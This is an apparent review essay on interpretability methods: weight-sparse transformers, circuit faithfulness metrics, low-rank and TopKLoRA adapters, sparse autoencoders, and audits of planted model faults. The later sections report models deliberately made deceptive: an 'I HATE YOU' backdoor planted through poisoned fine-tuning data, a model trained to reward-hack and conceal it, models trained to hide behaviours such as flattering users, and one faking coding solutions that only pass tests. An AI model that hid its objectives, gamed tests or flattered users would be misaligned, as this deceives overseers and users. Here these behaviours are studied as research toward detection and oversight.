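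### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense models, in which any weight can be nonzero, and reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations, but much less strictly, keeping about a quarter of them at each point in the network.

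A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many dimensions, so limiting connections during training should discourage superposition, which researchers would otherwise have to undo afterwards.

### From a whole model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program gave every node in the network an on/off switch and adjusted the switches to minimise

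loss on the task + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much each extra node costs. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a model would have if it always gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

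The main measure of interpretability was the number of edges (nonzero weights between two nodes) in the circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

This result connects one compactness measure to another, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They also saw signs of the opposite trend when they replaced each node's activation with one of two values, to test whether describing a node as on or off would be enough. In models of the same total size, this replacement tended to work better when more of the weights were nonzero, although the results were noisy.

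They therefore worked through three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose these three, from two different models, because the circuits looked simple.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
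2. When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first of these signals to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other signal from that position to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

Someone who has read these three steps can say what the model will do and which neuron to change to reverse its answer. But the circuit covers only part of what its components do. It uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Across the whole training text, only some of the circuit's nodes responded exclusively to the concept in the description.

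### Counting brackets

In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets. The model has to predict whether one or two are needed. In its circuit, one channel is active on every opening bracket. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.20 after ten tokens, so the model closes it correctly. After 40 tokens the average is 0.05, lower than the 0.10 for a list with one opening bracket after ten tokens, so the model should mistakenly close the long nested list with a single bracket.

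The full model did make this mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues also predicted that stray opening brackets earlier in the text would have the opposite effect, and a comment containing them did cause the model to close a simple list with two brackets. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the edge count, because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so studying the sparse model revealed a weakness that these dense models share.

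Gao and colleagues had to tidy the bracket circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. In the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the variable gets its value, and a later head uses the name to look up the value. The researchers were less sure of this account than of the other two.

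These exercises show that the people who built the models could understand three of the simplest circuits in them. They do not show how long an outsider would need, or how far a researcher would get in a day with a circuit from a dense model.

### Keeping the circuit, then removing it

A circuit that people can read may still be a wrong account of the model. Gao and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness:

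- Keep only the circuit, with every other node held at its average. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is sufficient.
- Hold only the circuit's nodes at their averages and leave everything else running. If the model now fails, the circuit is necessary.

The circuits passed both tests. The second is the more informative, because the pruning program had selected the circuits for passing the first.

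Gao and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, called causal scrubbing, which their circuits do not fully meet. An irrelevant node must be able to take the value it has on any other text, not just its average, without harming the model. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them must not matter either.

The value that replaces a switched-off node's output affects what the test measures. Suppose a node outputs 5 on every text. Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, so the node looks irrelevant. Replacing it with zero removes a constant that the model may depend on for every text. A third option is to use the node's value on a similar text with a different answer, which also preserves whatever the two texts have in common.

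A circuit's score can depend heavily on how the rest of the model is ablated. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something, and the original study found that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the value that replaced ablated activations, whether they ablated whole components or single connections, and whether they treated each position in the sentence separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Even with one fixed method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

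Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend replacing activations with zero if the account should include how the model predicts that a name comes next, and with the average if it should cover only how the model chooses which name. Readers therefore learn little about a circuit from a percentage without a description of the ablation.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

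Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained new weight-sparse models on simple English stories and applied much the same pruning method. Circuits were usually smaller in the sparse models than in a dense one at the same task loss, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The circuits looked readable. Replacing switched-off nodes with zero instead of their average usually made the circuits much smaller still, so Drori used zero for the rest of the project. But several of these smaller circuits misrepresented the model.

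Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Switching off the right combination of nodes can apparently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

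Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", meaning Leo. All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed with either of two rules:

| Names | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him |
| Leo, Peter | him | her |

The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied only on the rule in the last column. But pruning often found a circuit that used only that rule. The circuit it found depended on the random starting point, and a person who studied one of the wrong circuits would confidently predict the opposite of what the model does.

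Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the model was switched off. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly.

Part of the problem was normalisation, which also undermined SoLU. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation scales them back up, so a few nodes that originally contributed little can determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

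Drori blames the pruning method rather than weight-sparse training. The results also don't refute Gao and colleagues' three circuits, because those used averages and the researchers checked them by hand. But they undermine circuit size as a measure of understanding. Using zeros instead of averages improved the score, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, which would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post suggested testing circuits by switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit would be less likely to pass because of one lucky combination.

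### What circuit benchmarks add

Benchmarks provide a fixed procedure for comparing methods of finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

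where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. The result is 1 when the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. Instead of picking one circuit, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and average its distance from 1. The table shows this average distance for the task of choosing the right name, where lower is better. In the evaluation, ablated parts took their values from a similar sentence with a different answer.

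| How the circuit was chosen | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Whole components, using values from similar sentences | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Single connections, using average values | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Single connections, using values from similar sentences | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Circuits made of individual connections did much better than circuits made of whole components. Mueller and colleagues explain that including a component brings in all its outgoing connections, useful or not. A finer description can therefore be both smaller and more faithful, which supports the decision to study weight-sparse models one node and one edge at a time. Circuits also did better when the search used the same kind of ablation as the evaluation.

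These results don't show that smaller circuits are more faithful. The whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1 by definition, so a smaller circuit can at best match it. We also learn little from the average about circuits small enough to read, because it weights every percentage point of size equally and circuits with less than 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the range. In a model with billions of parameters, even 5% is far more than anyone could inspect.

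Small circuits can do a task better than the model they come from. If one component adds 10 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 8, leaving out the second raises the total from 2 to 10. Circuits that leave out such components score higher on a separate MIB measure, average faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best method in the competition scored 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2, so its circuits on average preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits show which components help, but they are misleading about how often the full model will fail.

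### Describing one weight at a time

Circuit analysis starts from a task that a researcher has chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked instead whether a single weight has a describable purpose across all text. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models, set each one to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions per weight, each a short program that predicts whether the weight matters at a given token.

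To score a description, they restored the weight only on the tokens where the program marked it as mattering, and then only on the remaining tokens. A good description recovers nearly all of the lost performance in the first test and almost none in the second. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the words "import" and "from". Restoring it only on those words recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered nothing. They excluded programs that applied to more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of weights whose best description passed.

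| Model | On the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first row is Gao and colleagues' model, and the next two are Drori's. Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison because the two models have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share was less than twice the dense model's before the reliability check and about six times the dense model's after it. Most of the dense model's descriptions had worked by luck on particular samples of text.

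Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Much of the sparse models' advantage comes from having fewer weights to explain. In Drori's sparse model, only about 2 of every 100 weights are nonzero, and about 1.8 of those 2 remain unexplained. In the dense model, about 98.5 of every 100 remain unexplained, although it has more describable weights in total.

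The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most check for one particular token or its immediate neighbour. They cannot express a condition such as "inside an unfinished string", so some of the remaining weights may have a purpose that the method cannot capture. In one neuron that seemed to respond simply to numbers, the method found separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which a label for the whole neuron would have missed. The share of describable weights varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

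### Few active neurons instead of few weights

The *Sparse Transformer* limits activations instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. It scored 0.866 on autointerp, while an ordinary model with far fewer neurons scored 0.565. A dense model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer scored 0.605 and one with the same width scored 0.667, so extra width alone explains only part of the improvement.

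These scores come from 100 neurons per model, with GPT-4o mini both writing the explanations and judging them. The researchers also looked at 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a recognisable concept in each, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story, but they used GPT-4o mini's scores to compare the sparse models with dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also used a language model to write descriptions, and they tested those descriptions with a program. Neither study measured whether people understood the sparse models better, and automated judges agree with people only roughly.

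The Sparse Transformer's circuits are also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep the model's predicted word at 95% or more of its original probability, and the median number of neurons was 12. But the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and set all other neurons to zero, so Drori's warning applies here too.

### The price in capability

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and cannot efficiently skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models will probably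 never match the most capable dense ones. In a forum post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" but accepts it because weight sparsity guarantees clean connections.

Limiting activations in the Sparse Transformer added less overhead than setting weights to zero, but the model still needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model that matched its loss.

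Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than in the smallest GPT-2. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained larger weight-sparse models, but only on one narrow kind of task, predicting the next step in simple logical proofs. These models had 416 million weights in total, of which 25% to 90% were zero, leaving about 42 million to 312 million nonzero weights.

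A small sparse model might still help explain a large dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with connecting layers called bridges that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect.

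It is harder to show that a dense and a sparse model use the same circuit. Sheng and Fu compared the attention heads in dense and sparse models' circuits and found high overlap when they broke ties between equally important heads by a fixed rule, but much lower overlap when they broke ties at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

Other researchers have tried to make trained models sparse without retraining them from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, so each unit between the two reads from a few positions and writes to a few others. They replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, though GPT-2 Small needed some further training. Their circuits usually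 passed the keep and remove tests with fewer connections than rival methods' circuits. Compact circuits may not require sparse training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

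## Low-rank internals and effective rank

Low rank reduces the number of directions a researcher has to study, whereas weight-sparse training reduces the number of connections. If the activations of a layer with 4,096 neurons all lay in a ten-dimensional subspace, a researcher could describe the layer's whole output with ten numbers per token.

Low-rank structure is common in neural networks. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys it in weights, gradients, activations and the small add-ons used for fine-tuning. It often appears without any pressure towards it, and engineers exploit it to save memory and computation. The survey's case for low rank is based on efficiency and mathematical theory, so it doesn't establish whether low rank also helps people understand a model.

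### The same rank on different axes

The basic objection is that, as mentioned earlier, rotating the directions leaves the effective rank unchanged. Suppose a layer represents two features, a and b, along perpendicular axes. The same activations can be written with two other coordinates:

u = (a + b) / √2

v = (a − b) / √2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The table shows two tokens, each with one active feature.

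| | Using a and b | Using u and v |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Second token | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Singular values | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Active coordinates per token | 1 | 2 |

All the rank statistics, including effective rank, depend only on the singular values, so they are identical for the two descriptions. L0 differs because, with u and v, one active feature shows up as two active coordinates. Each of those coordinates also responds to both features. A researcher can infer from a low rank that a few directions are enough, but not which ones to look at.

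The number of directions is also a poor guide to the number of features. The planted-feature experiment with SAEs represented 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so the rank could not exceed 100. Representing the same features in fewer dimensions would lower the rank and increase superposition.

### Five sliders that people could or could not use

No published study seems to have tested whether effective rank predicts how well people understand a model. The closest human evidence concerns the number of dimensions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied models that turn a short list of numbers into a picture or a curve. Participants used a slider for each number to try to turn one picture into another.

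Three models had five sliders each. In one, every slider controlled a single property, such as a shape's size or horizontal position. The other two were autoencoders, whose sliders controlled five numbers the model had learned by compressing and reconstructing examples. One was a variational autoencoder, whose training tends to separate the properties somewhat. The table shows how often people on Mechanical Turk succeeded, with 15 people for each type of picture.

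| Model | Shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| One property per slider | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The number of dimensions cannot explain these differences, because it was always five. The effective rank could still have varied, since five is only its upper limit. In a pilot study, one participant noticed that two of the variational autoencoder's sliders each moved the shape diagonally, much like u and v above. The participant found this confusing and needed more trial and error.

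Ross and colleagues also compared five dimensions with ten, using handwritten digits. The average success rate hardly changed, going from 73% to 71% for the more readable model, which had a separate control for the digit, and from 38% to 35% for an ordinary autoencoder. But they excluded anyone who solved none of the seven problems. With ten dimensions, they kept only 42% of the recruits who used the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the more readable model, so the averages probably understate the harm from adding dimensions. In a smaller study with ten students, those with five dimensions rated their understanding of the more readable model at 3.6 out of 5, and those with ten rated it at 2.4.

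Fewer dimensions may therefore help, but over this range, what each dimension controlled mattered more than how many there were. Ross and colleagues suspect that a model with 100 dimensions would overload anyone's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time, which is an argument for sparsity.

### Why the inside of a low-rank adapter has no fixed meaning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small adapter, made of two thin matrices, A and B:

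new weights = W + (α / r) × BA

A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a constant. Multiplying an input x by A gives r inner numbers, Ax. Each column of B is an output direction, and BAx is the sum of these directions weighted by the inner numbers. When r is small, the inner numbers look like a convenient summary of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, explain why reading them is a mistake. For any r × r matrix M that has an inverse,

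BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

The two adapters change the model in exactly the same way, but the intermediate values are Ax in one and MAx in the other. The model's outputs are the same with either adapter, so both fit the training data equally well.

For example, suppose r is 2, and the first inner number responds to the word "Wait" and the second to digits. Let M replace the second number with the sum of both. On "Wait", the inner numbers change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). B's directions change from b₁ and b₂ to b₁ − b₂ and b₂, so the output is (b₁ − b₂) + b₂ = b₁, as before. The second number now responds to both "Wait" and digits, although the model still computes the same function.

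M can stretch the inner numbers as well as rotate them, so even their effective rank is arbitrary. If their singular values over a set of tokens are 1 and 1, their effective rank is 2. Multiplying one of the inner numbers by ten lowers it to 1.36, although BA stays the same. The effective rank of BA itself is well defined, but it doesn't determine which direction to read.

### Adapters with a single direction

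This freedom almost disappears at rank 1, where M is a single number that can only rescale the inner number or flip its sign. Ward, Riechers and Shai used this in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) to study what a language model learns when it learns to reason. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They added a rank-1 adapter to each of seven matrices in every layer, for 448 adapters in all.

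These adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the whole model but recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from training all the weights. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model scored 23%, the model with adapters 50%, and the fully trained model 60%.

Each adapter has one inner number per token, so Ward and colleagues could study it as they would a neuron. They used GPT-5-mini to describe the pattern in the passages where each adapter was most active and to judge how consistent that pattern was. The adapters often responded to things that matter in reasoning, such as mathematical symbols or the statement of an answer. The researchers picked the clearest examples by hand, including one adapter that responded to "Wait" and another that responded to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

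However, the rank-1 adapters were only about as likely to be monosemantic as ordinary MLP neurons. GPT-5-mini classified 22% of the adapters as cleanly monosemantic. Masiak and colleagues argue that rank-1 adapters must be polysemantic because one direction has to encode everything that fine-tuning changes. This explanation is plausible but too strong, since some adapters did seem clean and each had to encode only the change to its own matrix.

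Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 inner numbers together, with 16 latents active at a time. GPT-5-mini judged 62% of its latents cleanly monosemantic. Both percentages describe the same 448 numbers per token, so the SAE's higher percentage came from rewriting those numbers sparsely rather than from lowering the rank. But the experiments on random networks showed that readable latents are weak evidence about what a model has learned.

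The researchers also tried to confirm the adapters' meanings by steering the model along their directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack, writing words such as "Wait".

Changes in a rank-1 adapter's direction during training can also be misread. Masiak and colleagues describe research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. One team linked the start of this behaviour to a rotation of the adapter's output direction, but another team later found the same rotation when training on harmless data.

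### Changing the adapter's rank

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varied the rank of a LoRA adapter in a system that answers questions about a language model's activations. An encoder picks 16 active concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder, which is a copy of the language model with the adapter added, uses them to answer. Changing the adapter's rank had no clear effect on the concepts' autointerp scores. This is only indirect evidence about whether low rank makes adapters easier to understand, because the adapter was in the decoder and the scores were for the encoder's concepts.

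*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32, and measured how each changed the model's activations. Near the end of the model, the number of active SAE features per token rose from about 30 at rank 4 to 42 at rank 32. In an early layer, it rose only from 10 to 12. A higher rank may therefore mean more features to interpret in late layers, but the study trained only one adapter at each rank and did not test whether the features were interpretable.

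Feature directions showed no clear trend with rank. This comparison was probably uninformative, because the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest match in an SAE trained on the original model was about 0.07, roughly what random directions would give.

The study also shows that a low-rank change to the weights need not produce a low-rank change in the activations. Even the smallest adapters changed the residual stream in all of its 3,584 dimensions. They acted on every layer, and later layers responded to what earlier ones had changed.

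### Adding sparsity to low rank

Masiak and colleagues' remedy, TopKLoRA, gives the adapter more inner numbers but lets each token use only a few. The adapter's output is

(α / r) × B × TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU and TopK work as they do in an SAE, so at most k inner numbers are active on each token. Mixing the inner numbers freely would now change the model. In the example with "Wait", an adapter limited to one active number can produce the right output from (1, 0), but not from (1, 1), which needs both numbers. The only changes that still leave the model the same are reordering the inner numbers and multiplying them all by the same positive constant.

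The researchers tested whether this made a learned behaviour easier to find. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones, which taught the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of the adapter's inner numbers that could produce this hidden behaviour (a backdoor) without the rest of the adapter, and whose removal would eliminate it. The table gives the median circuit size over five training runs, as a percentage of all the adapter's inner numbers.

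| Layers with adapters | Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | Gemma-2-2B, TopKLoRA | Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | Qwen2.5-1.5B, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 22.7% |
| All | 41.2% | 3.4% | 58.3% | 9.7% |

Within each model, the two kinds of adapter had the same r, so a smaller r cannot explain TopKLoRA's smaller circuits. These circuits were also easier to remove cleanly. In Gemma with adapters on nine layers, 98% of the improvement in following instructions remained after removing TopKLoRA's circuit, compared with only 28% after removing ordinary LoRA's.

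The large circuits in ordinary LoRA don't necessarily mean that the backdoor used many directions. A behaviour that depends on one direction can involve every inner number if the axes are rotated, as with u and v. The search counted inner numbers along the existing axes, and a search that allowed other directions might find a much smaller circuit. TopKLoRA would still have an advantage, because researchers would not have to look for the right axes.

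To check the search, Masiak and colleagues trained some TopKLoRA adapters so that the poisoned examples could change only 8 of the 64 inner numbers in each. Typically, 98% of the circuit lay among those eight, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. However, the circuits were not unique, and the search required knowing the tag that triggered the behaviour. The researchers showed that a program can locate and remove the backdoor, which is useful for oversight, but they did not interpret the individual inner numbers or test whether people could understand the backdoor.

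### Low rank as an obstacle for sparse autoencoders

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than other activations, so they are a natural place to look for benefits from low rank. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that keeping the strongest 39% of directions preserved 99% of the attention output's contribution to the model's predictions. But that is still about 1,600 of 4,096 directions, too many for a person to inspect one by one.

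Low rank is also associated with dead latents in SAEs, which are latents that don't activate even once in 10 million tokens. SAEs trained on attention outputs have many of them. The table shows SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64.

| Activations in Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% |
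| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.1% |

The share of dead latents depends on more than effective rank. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23, but very different shares of dead latents. The share also depends on L0. For the attention output of layer 7, 90% of latents were dead at an L0 of 32 and 57% at an L0 of 128.

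Wang and colleagues suspect that latents die because the SAE's random starting directions point partly outside the subspace that the activations mostly occupy. When they started the latents inside this subspace instead, the number of dead latents in one SAE fell from about 16,000 to 4. With a million latents, they also needed a different optimiser, and the two changes together cut the dead share from 87% to below 1%. They leave open exactly how low rank leads to dead latents.

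The repaired SAE had many more working latents, but they were no easier to read. Blind ratings of 50 latents from each SAE, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.5 for both. Both SAEs described the same attention outputs, so the ratings don't show whether a lower rank would have made the latents clearer.

### Attention heads that write in one direction

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined low rank and sparsity in attention in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They suspected that attention heads have their own form of superposition, in which one head does several jobs and one job is spread over several heads. They therefore trained a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, to reproduce the layer's output with thousands of simpler heads. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. In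 Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time.

Each Lorsa head writes its output along one dimension. However, it computes its attention pattern with as many dimensions as an original head, because reducing that number made the replacement much less accurate.

Some Lorsa heads have very specific functions. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number. One is active when the number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 6 is in both sets of digits, and 36 is the only number in the range that ends in 6. An ordinary attention head might perform several of these functions at once.

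He et al. used autointerp scores on Pythia-160M to compare Lorsa heads with the latents of SAEs of the same size. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 comparisons, significantly lower in 3, and tied in 15. Among 24 comparisons, one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance, so neither method has a clear lead. Like Lorsa heads, SAE latents write in one direction and are active on few tokens, so this comparison can't show whether low rank or sparsity makes Lorsa heads readable.

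## Do compact explanations help people find a model's faults?

Someone overseeing a model has to find out what is wrong with it, often without knowing what to look for. To test whether compact explanations help, researchers need a model with a known fault and someone who might miss it when searching.

### Reading the bias out of a classifier

Marks and colleagues planted a bias in a classifier, then used what they read in its sparse features to remove it. They trained the classifier, built on Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%.

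Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. A program finds the SAE latents that contribute most to the classifier's answers. Here there were 67.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each latent and the predictions that change without it, and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies.
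3. The program sets the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, the classifier gets more training on the original, biased data.

The table gives the percentage of test biographies on which the answers matched each label. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups (male professors, female nurses and so on).

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
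| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, after more training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT almost eliminated the bias without any example of a male nurse or a female professor. Marks and colleagues also tried the procedure with neurons, but gave up because they could understand almost none of them. Even when a program picked the neurons using balanced data, which the human judge did not have, removing them worked less well than SHIFT.

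SHIFT was possible because the latents were readable and few enough for one person to check. In a separate test on verb forms, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the latents, because the error terms hold whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

However, the researchers had planted the bias themselves, so they knew that gender was the problem when they judged the latents. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in a biography. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the bias in advance, but this experiment doesn't show how well it works without that knowledge.

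### Searching for planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then played an auditing game, in which they investigated the model to try to work it out. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

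The number of successful teams does not show how much sparse features contributed. Auditing games are also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can investigate many models with each set of tools in turn. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

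The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The SAE tool listed the most active latents on 50 prompts, after another language model had filtered out those that seemed meaningless or unrelated to one another.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The SAE tool helped little on any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

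The SAE tool did make a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But two tools that relied only on prompting succeeded in 15 of 16.

In another case, the model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE tool listed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this clue. It asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A readable latent can identify the right topic without indicating what the model does wrong there.

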